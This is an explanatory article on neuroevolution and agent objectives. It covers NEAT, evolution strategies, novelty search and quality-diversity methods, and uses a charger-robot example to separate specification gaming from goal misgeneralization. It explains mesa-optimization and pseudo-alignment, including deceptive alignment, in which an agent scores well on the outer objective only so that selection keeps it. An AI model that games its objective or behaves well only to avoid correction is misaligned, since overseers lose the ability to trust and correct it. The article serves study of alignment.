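# Evolutionary search for agent controllers, and whether the agents' objectives match the fitness functions that selected them

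## What is evolved, what does the selecting, and what counts as the agent's objective?

In evolutionary search, a computer program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each of them, drops most of the low scorers and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the rest. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the branch of the field that designs robots, traces the idea back to the dawn of computers. When the designs are artificial neural networks, the method is called neuroevolution. *neuroevolution book* (Miikkulainen, 2025) announced a textbook on the subject, covering decades of work on agents and recent uses on generative AI models.

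An agent's controller is the part that turns observations into actions. People who use evolutionary search write a fitness function rather than the controller itself. The fitness function scores each candidate controller, which determines which ones the search keeps or copies, and the designers take the one that scores highest. The score depends only on how a candidate performs in its trials, so two controllers that perform alike there get the same score even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere. A finished agent may therefore pursue something its designer did not want, or something the fitness function does not reward, and these two failures have different causes.

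### The evolutionary loop

As an example, a simulated robot is placed in a 4-by-3-meter room with a charger in one corner and a lamp above the charger. The robot has two wheels, a light sensor on each side and a few proximity sensors that detect walls. Each trial lasts 30 seconds, and the fitness function is 5 − d, where d is the straight-line distance in meters between the robot and the charger at the end of the trial. Because the room's diagonal is 5 meters, scores range from 0 in the opposite corner to 5 on the charger. The search has five steps.

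1. Encode. The program writes each candidate controller as a string of numbers, the genotype. Here the controller is a small neural network with a fixed layout, and the genotype lists the strength of every connection. The first hundred genotypes are random.
2. Evaluate. The program builds the network from its genotype, connects it to the sensors and wheels, lets the robot drive for 30 seconds and computes 5 − d.
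3. Select. The program picks parents, with better odds for higher scores. In roulette-wheel selection, one of two common methods that *Evaluating a Novel Neuroevolution and Neural Architecture Search System* (2025) describes, each genotype gets a slice of the wheel according to its fitness.
4. Vary. The program copies the parents, sometimes splices two of them together (crossover), and adds small random amounts to some of the numbers (mutation).
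5. Repeat. The offspring go back to step 2, until the program has used up its budget of trials or some robot is good enough.

Most robots in the first generation spin in place or drive into a wall. One happens to drift toward the lamp and scores 3 while its neighbors score 2, so more robots in the next generation resemble it. The designer never describes a route, a lamp or a way of steering.

Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, ran this loop on a physical wheeled robot 55 millimeters across. The arena measured 40 by 45 centimeters, and the charger was a black-painted corner with a light tower over it. A simulated battery lasted 50 time steps, a visit to the charger refilled it at once, and a life lasted at most 150 steps. At each step away from the charger the robot scored V(1 − i), where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the activity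 of the most active proximity sensor, so it gained points for driving fast and staying clear of walls. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot crossed the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its battery left, or roughly five steps.

The formula V(1 − i) has no term for recharging, but a robot that never recharged stopped after 50 of the 150 steps. Because Floreano and Mondada divided every total by 150, such a robot could score at most a third of the theoretical maximum. The battery, the limit on lifespan and the position of the charger therefore also helped determine which robots had offspring, and someone who read only the formula would not have predicted a robot that keeps returning to the charger. Floreano and Mondada had deliberately removed a term for driving straight, which they had used in an earlier experiment, and enriched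 the surroundings to see whether more complex behavior would follow.

### What the search changes

A controller can be almost any kind of program. *Evolutionary Robotics* mentions logic-based systems and fuzzy logic, but describes neural networks as the field's preferred choice because they accept raw sensor readings and can approximate a very wide range of functions. A network's architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the connections between units, and the function each unit applies to its input. Its weights are the strengths of the connections. Evolution can set the weights, the architecture or both. Floreano and Mondada fixed the architecture, with twelve inputs, five hidden units that also fed back into themselves, and two motor outputs, and evolved about a hundred numbers. When a search changes the architecture, evaluation often takes more computation,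 since the program may have to train each new network before it can measure how good the architecture is.

The word "controller" has a newer use for agents built around a language model, a large neural network that produces text. There it means the model together with its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that pass observations to the model and carry out what it writes. Without the harness, the model only continues a text and is not an agent. Architecture here means which calls to the model the agent makes and in what order, what each prompt contains, which tools the model can use, and what the agent stores between steps. The five steps stay the same, but the genotype is program code and prompt text instead of a list of numbers, and variation means rewriting it.

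The two cases differ in where the agent's objectives can come from. A random network starts with no competence or settled tendencies, so nearly everything it later does comes from selection. A harness surrounds a model that earlier training has already shaped, and the prompts may state a goal explicitly. If such an agent pursues something odd, the cause could be the search's fitness function, the model's earlier training, or the prompts.

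### Three objectives that can come apart

The intended objective is what the designer wanted. The agent's objective is what the finished agent pursues, as judged by its behavior in varied conditions or by its internal workings. The fitness function links the two, and in the charger example any two of these three can differ.

Suppose the designer wants robots that end up charged, and a thin partition stands beside the charger, with a way round it at the far end. One robot drives up to the wrong side of the partition, stops 10 centimeters from the charger, and scores 4.9. Another starts round the partition but is still 2 meters from the charger when the 30 seconds end. It scores 3, although it would have reached the charger in ten more seconds. The program copies the first robot, which will never charge. The search has worked as written, but the fitness function doesn't match the intended objective.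 Researchers call this result specification gaming.

Without the partition, the fitness function captures the designer's wish well enough. In every trial the lamp hangs over the charger, so a robot that steers toward the brightest light gets a perfect score. If the designer moves the lamp to another corner after the search has ended, the robot drives to the lamp. The fitness function would correctly give this behavior a low score, but nobody is computing it anymore. This failure, in which the agent's objective differs from the fitness function, is usually called goal misgeneralization.

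The comparison that matters in use is between the intended objective and the agent's objective, which can match even when one of the other gaps exists. For example, a robot evolved in rooms without partitions might head for the charger itself, wherever the lamp is. In the room with the partition, it would take the long way round and score lower than the parked robot, but it would be doing what the designer wanted. The parked robot would have a high score but an empty battery. A high or low score is therefore weak evidence about what an agent pursues.

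### Three ways to have an objective

Saying that a robot "pursues" the lamp doesn't specify what inside the robot the word refers to. The simplest candidate is an explicit internal reward, a signal that the agent learns to maximize during its life. For example, the robot's program might add a point whenever the battery level rises and strengthen the connections that were active just before. An engineer can read this reward in the program and see what learning reinforces, but the habits the robot learns may still fail to earn the reward when conditions change.

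An evolved agent may itself run a search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function represented within it. A robot that simulated ten routes, predicted the brightness at the end of each and took the brightest would qualify. Its objective would be the criterion it used to compare the routes. Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on the algorithm it runs, so it cannot be determined from behavior alone.

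In the weakest sense, an agent has a goal if that goal describes its behavior well. If a robot's left light sensor drives its right wheel and its right sensor drives its left wheel, light from the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot toward the light. Saying that the robot is trying to reach the lamp predicts its path very well, even though its controller is just two wires and makes no comparisons. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the limit of such descriptions with a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for an object that would, but the cap itself runs no search. One can always describe a bottle cap as maximizing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but that description is useless.

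Many evolved controllers have an objective in this descriptive sense only. One reason is that their tasks are simple. Tic-tac-toe, in Hubinger and colleagues' example, needs only a few rules for perfect play, and reaching a lit corner needs fewer. A second reason is that an evolutionary run spends thousands of trials on choosing a controller, while the controller has a fraction of a second to choose each movement. It is therefore more efficient to tune good reflexes during evolution than to have the controller work out each movement as it acts.

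Hubinger and colleagues put this trade-off into a toy model. Let P be the total optimization effort of the outer search, measured in bits (each bit halves the set of remaining options). Let N be the number of situations that each need a completely different policy, x the effort that the controller itself applies in each situation, and f(x) the price the outer search pays to find a controller capable of x. The effort that reaches each situation is then

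(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 100 bits and that a controller able to do 10 bits of search takes 60 bits to find. With one situation, reflexes get all 100 bits, and the searching controller gets 40 + 10 = 50. With twenty situations, reflexes get 5 bits each, and the searching controller gets 2 + 10 = 12. The searching controller does better once there are more than six situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are questionable, and the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy is a strong one for robots. A hundred rooms with a lamp over the charger count as one situation if "turn toward the light" works in all of them.

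Evolution must also be able to reach a controller that searches internally in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues count genetic algorithms among the methods of local search, which move from one candidate to slightly better neighbors. Half a route planner does not improve fitness, so evolution may be unable to reach a complete one even where it would outperform the alternatives. Memory, large networks and varied tasks favor search. Evolving architectures may favor it too. A compact genotype that has to produce layouts for many problems acts as what Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel, and the resulting pressure to compress may favor search because a general search procedure is a short description of many behaviors. These arguments are theoretical, and experiments are needed to determine whether particular trained systems search internally.

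Floreano and Mondada's robot shows how hard the classification is in practice. They describe the return to the charger as a sub-goal that the agent created itself, and their evidence includes more than the robot's path. The robot kept away from the charger when its battery was full, but drove straight there from each of four starting points when it had six steps of charge left. One hidden unit stayed quiet for most of the robot's life and became steadily more active once the battery ran low, and its activity varied with the robot's position and heading, like a map. When the experimenters switched the light tower off, the robot spent its last 18 steps driving in circles. Floreano and Mondada conclude that stimulus and reaction alone cannot explain the behavior. That seems right, since the same sensor readings led to different movements depending on what had happened before. But none of the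 tests found the robot comparing routes, and a map can influence its course without any such comparison. On this evidence, the robot has a fairly rich goal in the descriptive sense, with an internal state that helps to produce it.

### The vocabulary of "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which adjusts all the weights a little after each error. Their terms also apply to evolution, and they list a fitness function as one possible outer objective. They call the outer search the base optimizer. If it produces a system that is itself an optimizer, they call that system a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below."

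| Term | In selection by fitness | In the charger example |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The evolutionary loop | The program that scores, selects and varies genotypes |
| Base objective | The fitness function | 5 − d |
| Learned algorithm | The evolved controller | The robot's network |
| Mesa-optimizer | A controller that itself searches | A robot that simulates routes and takes the best |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion of that search | Predicted brightness |
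| Behavioral objective | The goal that the agent's behavior appears to serve | Reaching the lamp |
| Outer alignment | Agreement of fitness function and intended objective | Does 5 − d reward getting charged? |
| Inner alignment | Agreement of mesa-objective and fitness function | Does the robot's own criterion favor ending near the charger? |

The inner problem arises because the base optimizer chooses a controller by what it does and never by the criterion it uses. Hubinger and colleagues write this as two nested maximizations:

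θ* = arg max E(O_base(π_θ)), where π_θ = arg max E(O_mesa(π | θ)).

The controller's parameters θ (in evolution, whatever the genotype encodes) determine a policy π_θ, the agent's way of acting. This policy is the best one by the mesa-objective O_mesa. The outer search picks the θ whose policy does best by the base objective O_base, so any mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in the trials do equally well by O_base.

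A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across conditions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training conditions. The most common form of pseudo-alignment is proxy alignment, where the agent optimizes something that merely correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a route-planning robot that seeks brightness ends up near the charger as a side effect, while one that seeks battery charge goes there as a means and would leave for a loose power cable across the room. In approximate alignment, the agent's objective is an imperfect copy of the base objective because the network cannot represent it exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the agent behaves as the base objective requires only because of some limitation. A robot that seeks the brightest spot anywhere but looks only a meter ahead may settle under the charger's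 lamp, though it would go to a sunny window if it planned further. Deceptive alignment requires an agent that has a model of the base objective and scores well on it as a means to its own ends, so that the outer search does not change or discard it, which is far beyond a controller with a hundred weights.

Strictly, inner alignment applies only to mesa-optimizers. The robot with two crossed wires has no mesa-objective, so its trip to the misplaced lamp is not an inner alignment failure by that definition, even though the result is just as bad for the designer. The broader term "agent's objective" covers both robots.

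The other limit concerns selection without a score to maximize. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, warn against treating natural evolution as the optimization of fitness. Organisms have to be good enough to survive and replicate, and chance and the search for unoccupied niches also shape the outcome. Some artificial systems work similarly. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a simulated world of competing cells, a cell may try to reproduce once it holds at least 8 units of energy, if the neighboring place it picks is free. Such a threshold limits which cells can reproduce but does not rank those above it, so "base objective" describes it only loosely.

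### Evolving behavior and evolving a reward

In Floreano and Mondada's experiment, the genotype fixed every connection in the network for the robot's whole life, so evolution set the behavior directly. A search can instead evolve a learning rule or an internal reward and let experience set the connections. The charger robot would then start with random connections and a genotype of just three numbers: the points it gets for brightness, the points it gets for a rise in battery level, and the points it loses for a collision. It would learn from these signals over many minutes of driving. The fitness function would still compute 5 − d at the end, and the evolutionary loop would keep the reward settings under which robots learned to finish near the charger.

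Evolution is now what Hubinger and colleagues call a meta-optimizer, a system whose task is to produce an optimizer. The learning process is the base optimizer, the internal reward is its base objective, and the learned controller may still acquire an objective of its own. There are now three places, instead of two, where a mismatch can arise between what the designer wants and what the agent does. The designer could remove the mismatch between the fitness function and the internal reward by using a fitness-based reward, which copies the fitness function as directly as possible, for instance by giving points for every centimeter closer to the charger. Selection might not arrive at such a reward on its own.

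Hamidi and Deacon ask where rewards come from. In AI research, an engineer supplies them. According to the theories they discuss, animals' rewards derive from the body's need to keep conditions such as temperature and acidity within bounds set by evolution. Hamidi and Deacon stress that such needs are limits to respect more than quantities to maximize, and that a single reward number cannot represent every goal of this kind. An evolved internal objective may not resemble the one-line rewards that engineers write.

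Evolution can also set only part of an agent's behavior. *Neuroevolution Arena* compares three regimes in which evolution shapes different amounts of a cell's action network. In one, crossover and random mutation act on both of the network's layers. In another, they act only on the first layer, and part of the second layer starts from random values at every birth. The third applies no mutation to the action network.

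Evolution does not always produce agents that learn, even when it can. Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009), in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, point out that when learning improves fitness only slightly, it is easier at first to raise fitness without it, so evolution is likely to produce agents that do not learn. Floreano and Mondada had the opposite problem when they put obstacles in the arena from the start. Their fixed networks never evolved to reach the charger regularly, so the researchers proposed letting the robots learn during their lives.

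## How does evolutionary search find the structure of a neural controller?

Floreano and Mondada gave their robot's network five hidden units, which sit between the inputs and outputs, and let evolution change only the strengths of the connections, called weights. With too few hidden units, no set of weights produces the behavior, and with too many, the search has to tune more weights than the task needs. If evolution also changes the structure, the designer doesn't have to guess the right number, but researchers disagreed for years about whether this also saves time. In 1996 Gruau and colleagues evolved structure and weights together and solved the hardest version of pole balancing, a standard test in which a controller moves a cart to keep the poles on it upright. Three years later Gomez and Miikkulainen solved the same version five times faster, using a search that kept the structure fixed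 and restarted with another random number of hidden units whenever it stalled.

In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen argued in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* that evolving a network's structure is worthwhile if the search is done properly. Their method is called NEAT, after the paper's title ("topology" means the layout of units and connections). It had to recombine networks with different layouts, preserve a new part until its weights fit the rest of the network, and keep networks small.

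### The NEAT genome

A NEAT genotype consists of a list of units and a list of connection genes. Each connection gene records where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is on or off, and an innovation number.

Most mutations change weights slightly, but two kinds add structure. One adds a connection, with a random weight, between two units that weren't connected. The other puts a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. The program switches the old connection off, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. The signal takes nearly the same path as before, so the network's behavior changes only slightly.

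The innovation number comes from a counter that runs through the whole search. Each new gene gets the next number, and all its copies keep that number. If the same connection arises by chance in two networks in the same generation, both genes get the same number. The program can therefore match genes that share an origin without analyzing either network.

Without such matching, crossover tends to produce offspring that lack hidden units they need. Suppose a controller needs hidden units A, B and C. One parent's genotype lists them as A, B, C and the other's as C, B, A, and both networks work equally well. An offspring that takes its first unit from the first parent and its last two from the second is A, B, A, which lacks C. A network with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, and the problem is worse when the parents' networks also differ in layout.

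### A crossover by hand

The connections in this example follow an illustration by Stanley and Miikkulainen, but the weights are invented. Units 1 to 3 are sensors, unit 4 is the output, and units 5 and 6 are hidden. Parent 2 has the higher fitness.

| Innovation number | Connection | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2→4 | −0.5 (off) | −0.1 (off) | −0.5 (off) |
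| 3 | 3→4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2→5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5→4 | 0.4 | 1.1 (off) | 0.4 (off) |
| 6 | 5→6 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 6→4 | none | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1→5 | 0.6 | none | none |
| 9 | 3→5 | none | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1→6 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Genes 1 to 5 occur in both parents, so the program picks one parent's version of each at random. Genes 6 to 10 each occur in only one parent, and the offspring takes those of the fitter parent, so it gets 6, 7, 9 and 10 but not 8. Gene 5 is on in one parent and off in the other, which gives the offspring's copy a 75 percent chance of being off, and here it is off. The offspring has inherited hidden unit 6 with all its incoming and outgoing connections.

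### Species and shared fitness

New structure usually lowers a network's score at first, because nothing has tuned its weights yet. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and lets them compete mainly within the group. The distance between two genotypes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

D is the number of disjoint genes, which have no match in the other genome but fall within its range of numbers. E is the number of excess genes, which lie beyond that range. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and W is the average difference in weight between matching genes. Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and c₃ to 0.4 in most of their experiments, and put networks in the same species if δ was below 3.

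For the two parents above, genes 9 and 10 are excess, genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, and the matching weights differ by 0.5 on average. With N = 9, δ is 0.76 and the parents are in the same species. Stanley and Miikkulainen also allow N = 1 for genomes of fewer than 20 genes, which makes δ 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2. The parents would then be in different species and would rarely mate, because the rate of mating between species was one in a thousand.

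Within a species, networks share their fitness:

f′ᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(δ(i, j)).

The function sh is 1 for networks closer than the threshold and 0 for all others, so the sum is the size of the species. Each species then gets offspring in proportion to the total of its members' adjusted scores, which equals its average raw score. Suppose 40 networks of an old design average 8 points and 5 networks with a new hidden unit average 6. The two species split the next 45 places in the ratio 8 to 6, so the new design grows from 5 networks to about 19 even though its average score is lower.

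This protection lets NEAT start with the smallest possible networks, in which sensors connect directly to outputs. Earlier methods started with random layouts for variety, and some added a penalty for network size to the fitness function. Stanley and Miikkulainen objected that nobody knows the right penalty in advance, and that evolution may respond to it in ways the designer of the original function did not intend. NEAT leaves the fitness function unchanged and adds parts one at a time.

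### Balancing two poles

The test was a simulated cart on a 4.8-meter track with two hinged poles, one a meter long and the other ten centimeters. A controller succeeded if it kept both poles within 36 degrees of vertical for 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, it received the positions and speeds of the cart and poles. In the harder version, it received only the positions, so it needed some form of memory to tell which way the cart and poles were moving.

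| Method | Structure | Evaluations, speeds given | Evaluations, speeds withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | fixed | 307,200 | |
| Conventional neuroevolution | fixed | 80,000 | |
| SANE | fixed | 12,600 | |
| ESP (Gomez and Miikkulainen) | fixed | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| Cellular Encoding (Gruau and colleagues) | evolved | | 840,000 |
| NEAT | evolved | 3,600 | 33,184 |

On the easier version of the pole-balancing task, NEAT and ESP did not differ significantly in performance, although NEAT's networks had at most 4 hidden units and the fixed-structure networks had 10. On the harder version, NEAT was five times faster than ESP. Nearly all of that difference came from ESP getting stuck and restarting about four times per solution, while NEAT never restarted. Without the restarts, the two ran at similar rates. The finished controllers were about equally robust, and balanced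 the poles in 286 to 300 of 625 new starting positions, depending on the method.

For the harder version, all three methods used a fitness function that Gruau and colleagues had designed to penalize controllers that keep the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth, which takes no memory. The function was F = 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₂, where f₁ is the fraction of 1,000 steps survived and f₂ is larger the less the cart and the long pole have moved over the last 100 steps. It was meant to force networks to compute the missing speeds, but one of NEAT's solutions never computed the speed of either pole. Its only hidden unit fed back into itself and tracked whether the two poles were falling toward or away from each other.

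Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and reran the easier version. Without crossover it needed 5,557 evaluations, compared with 3,600 for full NEAT. With random starting layouts it needed 23,033, and 5 percent of runs found no solution within 1,000 generations. Without species it needed 25,600 and failed in a quarter of runs. With ten hidden units from the start and no growth, it needed 30,239 and failed in 80 percent of runs.

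These figures are good evidence that NEAT's parts depend on one another, but weaker evidence that a search has to grow its networks, because ESP, with ten fixed hidden units, did as well as full NEAT. The averages also leave out failed runs, so the figure for no growth rests on about four successes out of twenty. The version without species also had to start from random layouts, because new structure could not have survived without species, so it lacked two parts of NEAT.

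### Genes as rules for building a network

NEAT encodes a network directly, with one gene for each connection, so a network with a million connections needs a million genes. An indirect encoding instead stores rules for building the network. In Cellular Encoding, for example, the genotype is a small program of cell divisions that grows a network from a single cell and can use the same instruction in many places.

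HyperNEAT, a later extension of NEAT for large networks, gives every unit a position on a sheet. A second, much smaller network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, takes the positions of two units and computes the weight of the connection between them:

w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).

NEAT evolves only the CPPN. The program runs the CPPN once for every pair of units and leaves out connections whose weight is close to zero. A camera of 20 by 20 pixels that feeds a layer of 20 by 20 units has 160,000 possible connections, and a CPPN with a dozen connections can set all their weights. If the CPPN applies a bell curve to x₁ − x₂, each pixel connects most strongly to the units in its own column. If the CPPN uses the absolute values of x₁ and x₂, the left half of the network mirrors the right. A single mutation to the CPPN can change the whole pattern, but a CPPN cannot easily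 produce one irregular connection in an otherwise regular network.

Stanley and Miikkulainen chose a direct encoding in 2002 because indirect ones can bias the search in unpredictable ways. HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding, biases the search toward symmetry and repetition. If two controllers score equally well, the search is more likely to find the one with regular wiring. An evolved agent's tendencies can therefore come from the encoding as well as from selection.

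### How much behavior structure alone can carry

Evolution usually tunes weights and structure together, which makes it hard to tell which produces the behavior. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, separated the two by never training the weights. Their search starts from sparse networks without hidden units and changes only structure, by inserting a unit, adding a connection, or changing the function a unit applies to its input. To score a network, the program runs the task once for each of six weights (−2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2), giving every connection the same weight in each run. It ranks networks by average score, and in 80 percent of cases also by how few connections they have.

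One task was to swing a hanging pole upright from a moving cart and balance it. With one random weight shared by all connections, the best evolved network averaged 515 points and a conventional hand-designed network averaged 7. Training each weight individually raised their scores to 932 and 918. On a two-legged walking task, the evolved network had 210 connections and reached 332 points after full training, while a conventional network with 2,804 connections reached 347. The method also worked on images of handwritten digits, but less well. With the best single shared weight, an evolved network classified 91.9 percent correctly, whereas a small network designed for images had reached 99.3 percent long before.

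The swing-up network is small enough for a person to follow. Three connections from the cart's position pass through units that reverse the sign, so the network pushes the cart toward the center. A larger shared weight makes this push stronger without changing its direction. Another unit pushes the cart while the pole hangs still and stops pushing as the pole speeds up. Together, these two pushes swing the pole up for a wide range of values of the shared weight.

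When each connection had its own random weight, the same network averaged only 57 points, because the weights no longer all had the same sign. Gaier and Ha had first tried to evolve networks that could tolerate separate random weights. They seemed to have succeeded on pole-balancing and walking tasks, but then found a bug that had been setting all the random weights to the same value. They also tried evolving structures with one fixed weight of 0.7. That search was faster and produced higher scores, but the networks failed completely at 0.6. Networks became robust to changes in the weight only when they were scored over a range of weights.

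*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) instead starts with a large standard network whose weights are all different and random, and selects which connections to keep without changing the weights. The resulting subnetworks also perform well, but each depends on the particular weights it was found with. In both cases a network acquires a skill without any weight being adjusted, so an account of where an agent's tendencies are stored has to include the wiring.

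### Evolution strategies change only the weights

Evolution strategies, another branch of evolutionary search, keep the structure fixed. The version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, has no lasting population of rival designs. It has one list of weights, θ. At each step the program draws n lists of random numbers ε₁ to εₙ from a normal distribution, tests a controller with weights θ + σεᵢ for each, and records its score Fᵢ. Then it updates

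θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the perturbations and α the size of the step. Salimans and colleagues tested every perturbation together with its mirror image. Suppose ε scores 3, −ε scores 2, and σ is 0.1. The sum is 3ε − 2ε = ε, and the weights move by 5αε, toward the version that did better. Had both scored the same, the weights would have stayed put. On average, the rule climbs the slope of the mean score in the neighborhood of θ, so it approximates gradient ascent without computing any derivatives.

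Evolution strategies are easy to run in parallel on many computers. Workers that share their random seeds can reconstruct one another's perturbations, so they need to exchange only the scores. With 1,440 workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. The comparisons with gradient-based reinforcement learning are dated, since they use methods from 2015 and 2016. On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, one of those methods, to match its final performance. One hour of evolution strategies used about as much computation as A3C's published one-day runs, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

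The argument for when evolution strategies should do well has held up better than the scores. Policy-gradient methods explore by adding randomness to every action, and the noise in their estimates grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. Evolution strategies add randomness once, to the weights, so longer episodes don't add noise in this way. This makes them attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects, and no good estimate of future reward is available.

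Salimans and colleagues also noticed that their humanoids learned a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, which they never saw with TRPO, a gradient-based method. Two optimizers can thus produce quite different behavior on the same task, so we can't predict the behavior from the scoring rule alone.

### When rewarding the goal leads away from it

The partition in the charger example also stalls the search, because robots that have begun to find the way round it score less than those parked against it and leave fewer offspring. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive, because higher scores lead the search away from the solution. Evolving longer does not help much once nearly every robot descends from one that parks at the partition.

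Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed to stop rewarding progress altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The novelty of a behavior x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors μᵢ,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviors that were novel when they appeared. In their maze experiments a robot's behavior was simply the place where it ended up. A dead end near the goal earns a high score the first time a robot reaches it, but the score falls as others crowd in, and soon only robots that end somewhere else do well.

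Lehman and Stanley tested NEAT in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. With fitness based on distance to the goal, it found a solution in 3 of 40 runs. With fitness assigned at random, it found one in 4 of 40, so distance guided the search no better than chance. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes from such results that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful the scores of early attempts are for finding a way to reach it.

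Novelty search depends on a limited range of possible behaviors. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could always produce new behavior by wandering somewhere new outside it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search with ordinary fitness. The designer also has to decide which behaviors count as different. When the program compared robots only by their distance from the goal, it treated robots on opposite sides as the same if they were equally far from the goal, and 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

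When novelty search evolves robots in a maze, it selects parents by how unusual their final positions are, not by how close they came to the goal. The search stops when a robot ends up near enough to the goal. Because all of that robot's ancestors were selected for novelty, its evolutionary history doesn't show whether it would head for the goal in a different maze.

### Keeping the best of every kind

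Quality-diversity search rewards both variety and performance. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents the best-known method, MAP-Elites. The designer picks a performance measure and a few features in which solutions should vary. For robots, the measure could be speed and the features height and weight. The features define a grid, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far for one combination of height and weight. The program picks a random occupied cell, mutates the robot in it, and measures the offspring's speed, height and weight. The offspring takes the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow, heavy robot therefore stays in the grid until a faster one with the same combination of height and weight appears.

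Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid sorted networks by the length of their wiring and how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than the other methods and also found better networks than a search that selected for performance alone. The ancestry of some of the best networks explains this result, because it passed through distant parts of the grid where a search for performance alone would have discarded their ancestors. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment.

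MAP-Elites needs many evaluations to produce a diverse set of solutions. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce that number by using what solutions in different cells have in common. They argued that high-performing solutions probably concentrate in one part of genotype space even when their behaviors differ widely. If so, an archive of diverse behaviors may still consist of rather similar designs.

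### Evolving the objective function as well

If distance to the goal is a poor fitness function, a program could perhaps search for a better one. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, evolved a population of maze robots alongside a population of objective functions. The objective functions score candidates from outside, unlike an evolved internal reward. Each is a pair of numbers, a and b, between 0 and 1, and gives a robot the score

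a × (1 / distance to goal) + b × novelty.

Every objective function scores every robot, and a robot's fitness is the highest score it receives. An objective function's fitness is how much its a and b differ from those of other objective functions, past and present.

| Method | Maze 1, successes in 500 runs | Maze 2, successes in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |
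| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Fixed mix, a = b = 0.5 | 307 | 17 |

SAFE clearly beats the deceptive fitness function, but so does every other method that includes novelty, and a fixed equal mix does about as well as SAFE's evolved one. *New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation* (2024) presents SAFE as a way to automate the discovery of a good objective function, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. In the successful runs on maze 1, a averaged 0.85 and b averaged 0.99, which Sipper and colleagues interpret as a balance found by evolution. However, each robot keeps its highest score and both terms are positive, so pairs with large a and b win in any maze.

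The objective functions also get no credit for helping robots reach the goal. Sipper and colleagues had tried rewarding functions whose scores agreed with the robots' distance from the goal, but the search got stuck in the same dead ends as before. An objective function is useful if it leads to good robots many generations later, and this may not show in how well it ranks the current robots.

### Structure that survives without a function

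Networks that evolve freely tend to accumulate parts that do nothing useful, a process known as bloat. If extra size does not reduce fitness, selection does not favor removing an idle unit. Crossover can also spread idle parts. In NEAT, the offspring takes all the unmatched genes of the fitter parent, so it can inherit useless genes along with useful ones.

Starting with small networks reduces bloat but doesn't prevent it. In one of Stanley and Miikkulainen's tests, networks had to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which requires only one hidden unit. NEAT solved it in all 100 runs but found the one-unit solution in only 22, and its networks averaged 2.35 hidden units. Gaier and Ha penalized networks for having more connections in most of their rankings, but still found that many networks added much complexity for very little gain. The diagrams at the start of their paper show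 simpler networks than the highest-scoring ones.

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to what it does. In an easier maze that both methods always solved, Lehman and Stanley's fitness-based search produced solutions with 67 connections on average, while novelty search produced solutions with 25. The task and NEAT's settings were identical, and successful robots of both kinds typically drove straight through the maze. Someone who found the larger network might suspect that it plans or pursues an additional aim, but the extra connections may only result from a longer, less direct search. A small network can also do more than its size suggests. In the pole-balancing task, a single hidden unit was enough to make up for the missing speeds.

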